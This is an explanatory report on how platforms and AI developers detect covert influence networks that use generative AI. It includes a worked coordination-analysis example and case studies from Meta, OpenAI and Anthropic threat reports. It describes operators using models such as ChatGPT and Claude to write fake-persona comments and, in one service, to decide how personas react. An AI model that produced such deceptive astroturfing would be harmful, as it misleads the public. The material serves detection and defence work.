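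### Meta's claim that AI has not hidden the networks

Meta has argued for years that networks should be judged by their behaviour, a rule that its *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* gives as "behavior, not content". It removes networks for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning that accounts work together under false identities to mislead people. In May 2024, when Meta said that AI had not hindered its removals, David Agranovich, its threat disruption policy director, credited existing defences that included this approach, according to Dawn. In another statement that year, quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said that AI had brought operators only small gains in productivity. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* said that the company had still seen no "step change" in operators' ability to evade detection.

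The newest statement is Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August. Every network of this kind in the report used generative AI in some form Meta could identify, from profile pictures to automated systems for producing and posting content. Meta still concludes that behavioural detection remains effective, because operators find it hard to hide behavioural signals completely. But it is more guarded about the future than it used to be. It calls the defenders' advantage real "but likely not indefinite", and expects the contest to depend more on scale and speed of adaptation than on the quality of the content.

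These statements, like all the published cases, cover only networks that were caught. A better test would compare how long networks survived before and after their operators started using AI.

Meta also gives few details of its first leads. The August report contains nine short case studies of networks. In three, Meta says its own investigation found the network but doesn't explain what prompted it. In five, it doesn't say how it found the network. In the other, Meta found the "International Burke Institute", an invented think tank with AI-generated analysts, after reviewing information from OpenAI. The accounts' behaviour may then have shown Meta which ones belonged to the network.

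Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives better evidence for the company's position. An Iranian operation ran 294 Instagram accounts, plus a few on Facebook, aimed mainly at Americans. Some personas, such as a political scientist with a doctorate, wrote posts, and a larger ring of simpler accounts liked and shared them. The operators used AI-generated portraits and took care to hide their location. Meta reports that its automated systems still detected the operation early, and that it connected the accounts through their technical infrastructure and shared behaviour. By then, about 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram personas, though Meta found negligible engagement from real communities. When the operators returned, they replaced the elaborate personas with accounts that did little except comment. Automated systems caught some of these, and staff removed the rest.

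### How coordination analysis works

Coordination analysis measures how similarly accounts behave. In a common version, analysts list what each account shared and when, give rare items more weight, and compute how similar each pair of accounts is. They then keep the pairs above a threshold and identify the clusters those pairs form.

Suppose an investigator collects a week of posts from 1,000 accounts that discussed Marge's port. This example uses four of them: Marge and "Walt Brannigan", both invented by the firm, and two real residents, Dee and Tom. The investigator counts an item as common to two accounts if both posted it on the same day. A ten-minute window would rule out more coincidences but miss an operator who spread the posts over an afternoon.

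| Item | Accounts that posted it, out of 1,000 | Weight | Who posted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtag against the port, Tuesday | 500 | 0.3 | All four |
| Local newspaper's report, Tuesday | 100 | 1 | Marge, Dee, Tom |
| Article on an obscure blog, Tuesday | 10 | 2 | Marge, Walt |
| Second article on that blog, Thursday | 10 | 2 | Marge, Walt |
| Gardening video, Thursday | 10 | 2 | Tom |

An item's weight is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of 1,000 to the number of accounts that posted it. An item that all 1,000 accounts posted would get a weight of zero, since it doesn't help tell them apart.

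For each account, the investigator adds up the squared weights of its items. The totals are about 9.09 for Marge, 8.09 for Walt, 1.09 for Dee and 5.09 for Tom. She then adds up the squared weights of the items a pair has in common and divides the result by the square root of the product of the two accounts' totals. For Marge and Walt, the shared items total 8.09, so their similarity is 8.09 / √(9.09 × 8.09), or 0.94. Statisticians call this measure cosine similarity. It runs from 0, for accounts with nothing in common, to 1, for accounts with identical lists.

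| Pair | Similarity with weights | Similarity if every item counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Marge and Walt | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Dee and Tom | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Marge and Dee | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Marge and Tom | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Walt and Dee | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Walt and Tom | 0.01 | 0.33 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the weighted version keeps only Marge and Walt. The unweighted version also keeps Dee and Tom, two real people who used a popular hashtag and read the local paper.

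Finally, the investigator links the two accounts in each remaining pair. Accounts connected by a chain of links form a cluster, even if some of them have little in common with each other. A real resident who happens to resemble one persona can therefore end up in a cluster with all forty, unless the investigator requires each member to have several links.

The right similarity threshold depends on the accounts being compared. A sample of 1,000 accounts contains 499,500 pairs, so if just one unconnected pair in 10,000 passed the threshold by chance, investigators would have about 50 false links. They can set the threshold by checking how similar unconnected accounts with the same interest usually are, much as Yang and Menczer compared the links within fox8 with those among other people who talked about AI.

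None of the shared items in the list depends on the wording of comments, so they all still apply when a language model words each comment differently.

Rare shared details have helped Meta connect Pages and websites. Some of the Pages it removed in 2025 for promoting Russian interests in Africa disguised words in the same odd ways, such as "4ng0la" and "fr@nce", and ran the same or nearly the same advertisements, often within two days of each other. For IUVM, the Iranian outlet with the model's reply among its tags, Meta compared websites and found that several had the same combination of analytics tags, plugins and footer format. Public searches showed that this combination was very rare and led to a web designer who had run a core part of an Iranian network that Meta first removed in 2018. Many of the sites had also moved to new hosting addresses at the same time in early 2024, apparently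 to hide their old ones, but moving together made their connection easier to see.

### When supporters look like a network

Dee and Tom now join a mailing list for opponents of the port. The organisers ask members to share a petition on Saturday and a video on Sunday. Dee and Tom share both, as do eight other people in the sample. Each new item gets a weight of 2, and the similarity between Dee and Tom rises from 0.46 to 0.83. They now form a cluster, although they haven't deceived anyone. The same can happen to a band's fans on the night an album comes out, or to party volunteers during a televised debate.

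A higher threshold helps only until the supporters become better organised. Similarities that supporting the same cause wouldn't produce are more useful, such as accounts opened on the same day, one profile picture under two names, or logins from the same phone. Posting about other interests also makes a person look less like part of a network, as Tom's gardening video did for him. Operators know this, and Meta describes an Indian network whose personas posted about hobbies and studies to look more natural.

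The Pages in Africa fall between these two cases. Real people ran them. Many were freelance social media managers in countries such as Mali, Nigeria and South Africa, and some had profiles on hiring sites such as Upwork. Meta thinks they worked independently but received instructions from a common source outside its platforms, likely on behalf of people in Russia. In most cases, it found no evidence that they knew of the Russian backing. The similar advertisements therefore revealed real coordination but not who was deceiving whom. Meta removed the freelancers because they evaded its rules on political advertising and used fake accounts to return after earlier removals.

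Mistaken removals are difficult for people outside a platform to count. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the error rate at about one in ten pieces of removed content. The rate for accounts that Meta removes as members of a network could be higher or lower.

### Doppelganger's three laughing accounts

Doppelganger is a Russian influence operation that Meta first reported in 2022 and attributed to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. It spreads its material through imitation websites that it keeps replacing. In its May 2024 report, OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT users who generated comments in five languages for the operation. Accounts on X and 9GAG, a meme-sharing site, then posted the comments.

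On 9GAG, the accounts had celebrities or cats as profile pictures and posted in channels for pets, sport or dating advice. One posted footage of Gaza in the motor vehicles channel, with a comment above it about Ukraine and the American border. Each time the campaign posted a meme or video, three to five other accounts replied with something like "hahaha" or "lol". Most of these accounts were created on the same day, and all of them engaged only with the campaign's posts.

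Other users often called the campaign's accounts bots. Under the Gaza video, the three earliest replies came from accounts opened in late April 2024, while the three users who denounced them had accounts that were one to ten years old and showed a wide range of activity. Such a difference would help distinguish a network from ordinary people who happen to agree. The post about Ukraine and Gaza received 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes, and the upvotes on the campaign's posts came mainly from its own accounts.

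OpenAI could find these accounts by looking for text from its own models, and it also drew on years of published research into Doppelganger. It used the matching dates as confirmation. The 9GAG users had neither advantage. They still reached the right conclusion from what they could see on the page, but they had no way of knowing who was behind the accounts.

On X, typical posts had about 1,000 shares but no replies or likes. OpenAI took this as a sign of fake amplification, since it would be strange for a thousand people to share a comment without any of them liking it. Anyone who saw the posts could see these numbers.

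The accounts that wrote the posts would have been much harder to connect by coordination analysis. Most posted only once or twice, which left little to compare, and their links looked random. One address, for example, appeared to be for a site selling solar panels. To find what the accounts had in common, an investigator had to follow the links, which redirected to websites that researchers had already tied to Doppelganger.

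The websites were also meant to show each article only to people in the country it was written for, which keeps foreign researchers out. However, some English, German and Polish articles opened only for visitors with a French IP address, so their intended readers could not see them. OpenAI considers this a mistake by the operators. Members of the public could in principle notice it, but only by trying the same link from several countries.

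Doppelganger behaves differently on Facebook. Meta describes advertisements there with a short text over a picture, no link and no attempt to build an audience, and says its automated systems usually block them before anyone sees them. The company once observed that the operators changed many of their methods on its platforms but kept to older tactics elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Old Meets New in Online Influence* suggests that researchers with access to the data could test this by comparing platforms. If Meta is right, the operators change only the behavior that a platform detects, so a signal can stay useful on 9GAG long after it has disappeared from Facebook.

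Repeated detection has not stopped the operation. It went quiet on Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and returned in March with advertisements aimed at Hungary before the election there. By late May it was targeting France and Germany again.

### One face on several accounts

STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm, ran another of the operations in OpenAI's 2024 report. OpenAI nicknamed it Zero Zeno, "Zeno" for the founder of Stoic philosophy and "Zero" for how little engagement it attracted. Its personas posted about the Gaza war, Muslims in Canada, Qatari investment in the United States and the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation. STOIC used OpenAI's models to write comments and to create fictional people of a specified age, gender and location.

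Many of the accounts had portraits that appeared to come from a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator that can produce faces of people who don't exist. Such faces are easy to download in any quantity, but OpenAI found several accounts with the same face, and sometimes two or more of those accounts replied to the same post.

Like any other shared item, a shared profile picture is stronger evidence that accounts are connected if it is rare. Thousands of strangers use the same film star or cat as a profile picture, so the pictures on Doppelganger's 9GAG accounts did not connect those accounts. A computer-generated face should be almost unique. Two strangers might still download the same one from a popular collection, but they would be unlikely to make the same complaint under the same post.

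The accounts also changed subject in ways that suited a firm with several campaigns better than a person. Between 1 and 4 May 2024, one account went from an ordinary post to one about Canada, then one about India. Other accounts moved from Canada to the Histadrut. The accounts' replies seldom related to the posts they answered. Under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music, a persona complained that Qatar was "buying up" America.

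Any reader could have noticed all this. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab described some of the network's accounts in March 2024, before OpenAI's report came out. After the platforms disabled those accounts, the operation acquired new ones. OpenAI doesn't say that the repeated faces prompted any investigation, so they are best counted as confirmation.

### The Kenyan news page that began as Farmtown5

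OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it began investigating an operation it calls No Bell after a lead from Meta, and that it banned a ChatGPT account that probably originated in Russia. The user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in a manager's Russian-language instructions. The operation's name refers to an article arguing that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The author told ChatGPT that the article was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team.

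Meta published its own description of the network the following month, without the nickname. It had removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages that posed as local news sources in countries including Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The campaign began in August 2025, and its operators spent around $7,000 on advertisements, mostly in euros and US dollars. The case shows that a platform can find such a network before the AI developer does. Meta doesn't reveal what first drew its attention, so it is unclear whether the accounts' behaviour was the clue.

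A few of the Pages publicly listed the countries their administrators worked from, which included Russia and Ukraine. This casts doubt on an outlet's claim to be African but doesn't disprove it, since a real Kenyan newspaper might have a web editor abroad. The locations also don't show who employed the administrators or was behind the articles, which praised Russia and criticised Ukraine even though some administrators were in Ukraine.

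Facebook's record shows that one Page, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that it was bought. OpenAI infers that the operators acquired it from a supplier unconnected to the campaign. A bought Page can come with followers and an older creation date, so a reader who checked only the date would have been reassured.

Many of the operation's longer articles appeared on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen and worked at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI's investigators found no record of him in Norway's national research archive or the Bergen university library, but they found his photograph on the profile of a St Petersburg law student on a Russian networking site for lawyers, apparently from the 2010s. An editor could have made the same searches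 in an afternoon. An earlier online report had already concluded that Godsin did not exist. Catalogues have gaps, so an empty search is weak evidence on its own, but it is hard to explain for an author with 53 published articles and someone else's photograph.

OpenAI saw only part of the network. It described one Page with about 3,000 followers and three new ones with almost none, while Meta counted about 30,000 followers across all 29 Pages. The ChatGPT user also worked with Google's Gemini, asking ChatGPT to write prompts for Gemini and to change an image that Gemini had apparently made. No Bell fits well with Meta's earlier argument, in its 2025 report, that when operators divide their work among several models, their activity may be easier to recognise on the platform, where the results come together.

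### What readers can check and what only the platform can see

Outsiders and platforms often examine the same trait, but the platform has a more complete version of it.

| Trait | What a reader can often check | What only the platform can see |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Creation dates and a Page's earlier names | Which device or connection opened each account |
| Location | The countries some Pages list for their administrators | Login addresses and the telephone numbers used to register |
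| Identity | A repeated portrait, or a degree that no library can confirm | Whether one person logs in under several names |
| Activity | Public posts, links and replies | Private messages, rejected friend requests and deleted posts |
| Popularity | The numbers of shares, likes and replies | Which other accounts the sharers control or resemble |

Outsiders can see only what a platform chooses to display. In another operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report, six Facebook Pages posed as Argentine news outlets. All six had registered on 14 or 15 October 2025, but only four displayed their administrators' locations, which were in Pakistan, Uruguay and Armenia. Once a platform removes a network, outsiders can no longer see it, although Meta publishes some technical indicators and lets vetted researchers study posts that used to be public. These researchers can repeat the part of an investigation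 that used public evidence, but they can't check what Meta reports about logins.

Platforms can also search continuously, without waiting for complaints. Meta's Deep Entity Classification system uses machine learning to find patterns in how accounts behave and connect to each other, such as rapid friend requests and coordinated actions. Reddit's filters caught some of the AI personas on its debating forum r/changemyview even though readers there had not raised concerns.

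Operators also disguise the signals that only platforms can see. Meta's August 2026 report describes an Iranian network that connected only through American and Canadian IP addresses, and another that used separate staff and devices for each of its invented news brands. A Russian network registered accounts with telephone numbers from the places where its personas supposedly lived. Account creation dates may become less useful as well. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, and believes the owner was storing them until they were old enough to look trustworthy.

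Links between accounts can also be scarce simply because some schemes don't need them. A network in Uganda ran 5,000 Instagram accounts that impersonated charities and asked for donations. The accounts hardly followed or messaged anyone. They posted distressing videos that spread without help, so they produced few of the connections that Meta's enforcement usually relies on. But the operators reused material, and sometimes the same animals appeared in appeals on many accounts at once.

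## AI developers' records: matching prompts to public posts

In Uganda, Meta had few links to follow because the accounts hardly contacted one another. But accounts that never interact on a platform may still post text that ChatGPT or Claude generated for the same user, and only the AI developer can see that. Marge Pelletier's neighbours see ten residents complaining about the port, while the developer has a single message in which one employee asks for ten comments by ten different residents.

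### What operators tell the model

Messages like that one are the main reason to use developers' records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a user in Kenya who asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous public comment. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Many Kenyans presumably welcomed this, so a reader could not have recognised the campaign from the opinions in the tweets. The user did the same for retail brands.

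Operators also tell a model things they would not say in public. One operator in rural Bangladesh, who used Claude to invent political news for viewers with limited literacy, wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic blocks Claude in Iran, but three Iranian operators reached it using VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly named their institutions, jobs and locations in conversation. Anthropic compared these details with the letterheads on their documents and with public sources.

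The developer may also see a network before it has posted anything. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account whose user was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The user had also prepared more than 255 synthetic social media accounts, apparently for later use. Anthropic does not think anyone had started using them, so a platform would have had no suspicious behaviour to detect.

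Once an operation goes live, the developer can no longer see it. Anthropic says it then relies on public research, data from other companies and press reports.

### From a prompt to a public account

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their methods only in outline, but their cases suggest a sequence of four steps.

First, the developer learns of suspicious use, which can happen through its own monitoring or a tip. In its 2025 report, Anthropic credits its classifiers and two methods, Clio and hierarchical summarisation, which let staff look for patterns across large numbers of conversations.

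Next, investigators work out which accounts belong to the same operator. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but a program called "fake_news_3.py" requested everything in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected the accounts, but such an unusual format could have helped.

Users in the same operation can also differ from each other. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on the operation behind a set of false Argentine news Pages. One user, in Pakistan, prompted in English, while others wrote mainly in Russian. All of them worked on the same subject, the arrest in Argentina of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader. On 26 October 2025, one of the Russian speakers used ChatGPT to edit an article defending Rudnev. News sites carried the article the next day. The operation also generated a Facebook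 comment that linked to it.

Investigators then search the public internet for the model's outputs. They can search for a distinctive sentence from a generated comment, for example. OpenAI's *Operation "Helgoland Bite"* (2025) describes ChatGPT-generated German texts about NATO and the 2025 German election that investigators found on a Telegram channel. OpenAI uses its own models in such work and says this has cut some tasks from hours or days to a few minutes.

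Investigators can check whether the account that posted the text has posted other model outputs from the same users, who replies to it, and what it published before. They can also pass its name to the platform, which can see the account's logins.

### Identical wording and similar style

An exact match connects Marge's comment to a particular user, prompt and time. A text detector, which guesses authorship from style, can't identify who requested the comment, and it might give a real resident's complaint the same score if she had ChatGPT tidy it up.

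A match is stronger evidence when the text is long and hard to predict. Marge's comment is 30 words long. Suppose a stranger sends the same model the prompt that produced it. If the model has a 50% chance of repeating each word, the stranger will get the identical comment about once in a billion attempts (2³⁰). Political comments are often more predictable. With an 80% chance for each word, the odds are about one in 800 (0.8³⁰), so coincidental matches could happen on a popular topic. At the same 80%, a three-word comment would match about half the time.

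Repeated matches between an account's posts and one user's outputs are much better evidence than a single match. Even if each word had an 80% chance of matching by coincidence, the chance of five separate 30-word comments all matching would be less than one in 300 trillion.

Investigators also have to check which text came first. Operators paste other people's writing into a model to have it translated or summarised, so an investigator who searches for text from the prompts as well as the outputs could find accounts the operation was watching. An output that appears in the records before it appears on X is evidence of where the tweet came from, but a tweet that a user pasted into ChatGPT after it was posted is only evidence of what he was reading.

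Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the operator controls the account. Somebody else may have copied the text from an earlier post or received it from the operator as a suggestion.

### Bad Grammar: one user on both sides of an argument

In May 2024, OpenAI reported a Russian network on Telegram that it believed nobody had reported before. According to OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024), the network's users asked OpenAI's models to debug code that was apparently meant to post on Telegram automatically. They then generated comments in English and Russian in reply to particular posts, and at least a dozen Telegram accounts appear to have published these comments.

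For the English comments, the users specified personas from different demographic groups and from both sides of American politics. These comments often started from immigration, economic hardship or the day's news and ended by arguing that the United States should not support Ukraine. For the Russian comments, the users mostly gave the model a theme instead of a persona. These comments typically accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption and of betraying their own people.

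Sometimes two personas took opposite sides in comments under the same post. OpenAI suggests that the operators may have wanted to attract particular audiences or create division. The tactic also makes the accounts harder for outside analysts to connect, since grouping accounts by what they support would put the two personas in separate groups. OpenAI's records showed that both comments came from the same network of users.

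The records also let OpenAI follow the network when it changed subject. After the terrorist attack in Moscow on 22 March 2024 and the detention of four Tajik nationals, the campaign started using new Telegram accounts that called for unity between Tajiks and Russians.

Hardly any real people seem to have taken part in these conversations. The Russian network concentrated on three Telegram channels. According to Meta, one of these, supposedly run by a conservative American veteran, was of Iranian origin, so the network's fake American personas were commenting on the posts of another fake persona. The users also occasionally generated what looked like private messages, which OpenAI thinks were part of a conversation with a cryptocurrency scammer. Few comments received a like or a reply, and OpenAI put the operation in Category 1 on the Breakout Scale.

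Bad Grammar also posted refusal messages. In its May 2024 report, OpenAI lists them as an example of human error, alongside a model reply that ended up among the tags on IUVM's website. OpenAI doesn't say that a refusal started the investigation, and its case study of Bad Grammar doesn't mention one. Any reader of the Telegram channels where Bad Grammar posted could have found the refusals, much as Twitter users could have found fox8's. OpenAI may have found them only when it searched for the network's other outputs.

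Refusals are model outputs, so a developer can match them to its records too, but they are usually weak evidence because many users receive nearly the same apology. In this case, the stronger evidence came from several Telegram accounts that repeatedly posted comments matching text the network had generated. These matches confirmed that a model had written the comments and who had requested them, but OpenAI attributed the network only to "individuals from Russia", without naming an organisation.

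### Spamouflage's ten replies

Spamouflage was already well known when OpenAI found it among its users. According to Michigan Public (2024), researchers have followed the Chinese operation since 2019, and Meta has linked it to Chinese law enforcement and called it the largest covert influence operation the company had disrupted.

In April 2024, an account on X posted an English comment criticising Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, and received ten replies. OpenAI found that the operation had used OpenAI's models to generate the post and all ten replies, which came from accounts that used the operation's content. An outsider could have noticed that the post had ten replies and hardly any likes or reposts, but could not have known that the whole conversation came from one source.

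Once a match had identified an account, investigators could also use the rest of its history as evidence, including posts that no model had written. Many of the accounts posted more hand-written material than AI text, and some of the hand-written material was in English that no native speaker would have produced. One account posted a generated comment on 19 April and an apparently hand-made post and picture on 22 April. A detector of AI text would have had no basis for flagging the second post.

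OpenAI's records also connected the users to a website, revealscum.com, which published personal information about Chinese people abroad who criticized the government and called them traitors. In 2023, the users had asked for help with code for the site's design. None of the site's text came from OpenAI's models, so a search for matching text would have missed it.

Some of the other requests were more informative about the staff. One operator asked about camera lenses, and another used the model to complete what appeared to be a test for members of the Chinese Communist Party. A few prompts asked for favourable comments about a visit to Uzbekistan by China's Minister of Public Security. OpenAI found these interesting because the FBI had attributed some of Spamouflage's earlier activity to a unit in that ministry, though the prompts don't prove who gave the orders.

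OpenAI doesn't say what first drew its attention to these users. Its investigation built on years of published research, so its records may have added to a known case rather than started a new one. The posts drew little attention, and for some of them, the only views OpenAI could find came from its own investigators.

### Fish Food: seven tweets from one prompt

Rybar is a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, an operation it calls Fish Food. Rybar's own accounts and website published some of what these users generated. The main user also generated batches of English comments, and investigators found exact matches for many of them on X and Telegram accounts that had no declared connection to Rybar.

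The user generated seven tweets with one prompt. OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since all the text came from one prompt, OpenAI concludes that the size of each account's audience probably mattered more than the use of a model to write the tweets.

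The figures mostly support this. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers, but its tweet had about 2,600 times as many views. It got roughly one view for every four followers, compared with one for every 15 on the smaller account. Something besides the follower count must have helped, such as the choice of tweet, the time of day or X's recommendations.

The six matches are strong evidence of a common source because each account published a different item from a private list. Six strangers copying Rybar posts would probably have copied the same one. OpenAI also found four Telegram accounts posting text from another batch. Two of the posts quoted the other two, which would have looked to readers like independent channels noticing each other.

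But the matches don't establish that Rybar ran all these accounts as fake personas. An account with 600,000 followers could belong to a real commentator who accepts suggested posts, for money or out of sympathy. OpenAI calls the ChatGPT activity a content farm and says it could not confirm how the text got from the user to the accounts. The accounts also seem to have posted material from elsewhere. An investigator would need the platforms' login data to find out whether one person ran them.

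OpenAI placed the operation at the top of Category 3 because its content had spread widely on several platforms but no mainstream news outlet had picked it up. The same user also drafted sales proposals for influence campaigns in Africa, including work on the ground. OpenAI found no sign of the proposed activity there.

### A service in which Claude chose the reactions

In April 2025, Anthropic reported on an operator who used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients. Each account had a persona with its own political views. Claude wrote the personas' comments in suitable languages and produced prompts for image generators. It also decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts.

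The clients were all outside the United States. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the accounts supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests. The personas mostly expressed moderate opinions and were designed to last rather than go viral. They engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but this figure doesn't measure how many people they persuaded.

A model that decides how a persona reacts to each post could produce more varied behaviour than fox8's program did, and the platform would lose a useful signal. The AI developer gains one, because the operator's software has to send the model some description of the persona and the post, and the model's decision becomes part of the developer's records. A like has no wording to search for, but an investigator with a list of decisions could look for accounts that had carried them out.

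Anthropic banned the operator but did not establish whether a government was behind any of the campaigns. It credits its detection methods for all the cases in the report together and doesn't say which method first detected this one.

### Electricity bills, tariffs and a false think tank

In June 2026, OpenAI described two groups of users, probably in China, whose prompts revealed information that their posts alone would not have. Users in the first group, which OpenAI calls the "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments written as if by Americans of various backgrounds, complaining that AI data centres were raising their electricity bills. They also requested comic strips about a grid operator's auction prices, based on an article in a real regional newspaper. Accounts on X posted the results with links to real news stories.

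Many Americans sincerely hold the same opinion, and OpenAI acknowledges that the operators were exploiting existing concerns. Anyone who treated the opinion as a sign of a fake account would mostly have accused real people. The prompts distinguish the operators from sincere posters, because a worried American customer has no reason to ask in Chinese for a post written as an invented American.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for comments and cartoons about American trade policy and specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI found the resulting posts on X. It also found accounts there claiming that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, which OpenAI said was false. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so exact matching could not connect them to the operation.

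OpenAI's records identified some of the accounts in the network, and activity on X linked others to it that the records could not identify. These other accounts reposted the campaign's material, and on one occasion accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours. The accounts that quoted it had all been opened in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them without any help from OpenAI.

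The account that posted one of the Trump cartoons had also shared images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had used. OpenAI says this overlap is not enough to connect the two operations, since anyone can repost a picture.

The International Burke Institute, the invented think tank that Meta investigated after receiving information from OpenAI, also came to light through a small part of its activity, its AI-generated social media posts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), users in Russia had prompted ChatGPT in Russian for posts, mostly in English, that promoted the institute, and had told it to remove any sign that the writers were Russian. The posts led investigators to the institute's website, where none of the articles came from OpenAI's models.

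OpenAI checked 36 articles on the website that were linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. An article on Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Germans call that coalition the Ampelkoalition, so the article was most likely a machine translation from a Slavic language.

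Outsiders could check this part of the case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. This is good evidence that the institute was a sham, but the evidence connecting the site to Russia comes largely from OpenAI's account of who was using ChatGPT. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

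### When the trail stops

The results of matching were uneven across the nine influence cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic says it found seven of them through its own detection systems or investigations. The other two began with tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to a Russian operator who produced material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's tip was about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service, and it led Anthropic to the Kenyan user with the batches of 50 tweets.

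A French advertising agency, LKM Company, left the easiest public trail to follow. Its user had Claude rewrite real news stories for about 70 false news sites, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants for different countries. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. All the sites shared one installation, so investigators could connect them to a single Claude account without finding a match for every article. On 11 September 2025, the sites also published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

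Matching was less productive with four users who wrote for Russian state media. For one, the only exact match Anthropic found was a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. Headlines that differed slightly from Claude's text appeared at the news agency RIA Novosti. Another user's text appeared word for word on Sputnik Africa's X account. These matches show that some of the output reached an audience, but Anthropic could not tell how much of what the outlets published had passed through Claude.

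The Bangladeshi operator turned Claude's stories into audio and video, and search engines can't find sentences that are only spoken. Anthropic found videos on several channels that fitted the operation but could not identify where all of its output had been published. People linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK left even less to search for. They had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to hold private conversations with his contacts in his name. Only the recipients and anyone who could see the Claude account knew about those messages.

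### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI and Anthropic investigate their own users, choose which cases to publish and write the reports. Anthropic says it selected its cases because they were notable or new, and that they aren't typical of misuse. The share of these cases that began with Anthropic's own detection is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share among all such operations.

Readers can check the public part of a case if the posts are still online or someone has archived them. They can compare two tweets and look up when someone registered a website's domain. But they can't see the full prompts, when the model produced each text, or the searches that found nothing. When OpenAI reports that it found six tweets out of seven, an outsider can confirm that the six exist but has to trust OpenAI that they came from one prompt.

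The published details don't always agree. Anthropic's summary of trends refers to testimony written with Claude and "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". But in its case study of the operation, which it links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, Anthropic says it can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. An independent reviewer with access to the records might explain the difference.

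Some of the ratings are also hard to reconcile with the reported findings. Anthropic places the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale but found no evidence that its content had spread beyond the accounts that posted it, which sounds like Category 2 by Nimmo's definitions. OpenAI's June report says that posts from the data centre campaign appeared on several platforms, but gives the activity a single-platform rating. These discrepancies concern reach and cast little doubt on who wrote the posts. Outsiders noticed them only because the scale's definitions are public, and they have no equivalent way to check a claim about a prompt.

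Operators' own figures need particular care because firms that sell influence have a strong incentive to inflate them. One such firm, a Turkish technology company, used Claude to build a control panel for about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. According to the panel, the network had generated millions of likes and views on posts by one senior official. Anthropic could not verify these numbers.

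OpenAI had an interest in the June cases because it depends on data centres and the second campaign was attacking its reputation. Its conclusion may still be right, and it reported that the campaigns had attracted little attention. But opponents of data centres might reasonably want someone outside OpenAI to examine the records before they accept that foreign operators had joined their side.

Even an honest developer sees only the work that passes through its own models. Anthropic thinks the Bangladeshi operator took the picture prompts to another company's image generator, because Claude could not make pictures. Some operators also reach a model through third-party services that hide their IP addresses. ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a Chinese campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI learned of this only because the same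 user came back two weeks later and asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report.

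## Documents that operators wrote about their own work

The user who came back with a report on the Takaichi campaign wanted help with office work. Persona networks have staff, budgets and clients, so people have to write plans, progress reports and sales pitches. If the firm behind Marge Pelletier bills its client every month, an employee has to list what the forty residents posted, which hashtags they used and how many accounts the platform closed. When the employee asks a model to tidy the list, the AI developer receives a summary of the whole campaign, including comments that people wrote by hand or with another company's model.

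Unlike a refusal posted under Marge's name, this mistake is invisible to her neighbours, and a filter on her posts would not prevent it.

### A refused plan and a progress report

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. She became Japan's first female prime minister soon afterwards. OpenAI connects the account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, but gives little detail about how it established this.

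The plan had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi
- criticising her stance on immigration, partly through emails to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents
- using fake accounts and local internet users to complain about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- stirring up anger about American tariffs, to distract from relations with China
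- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

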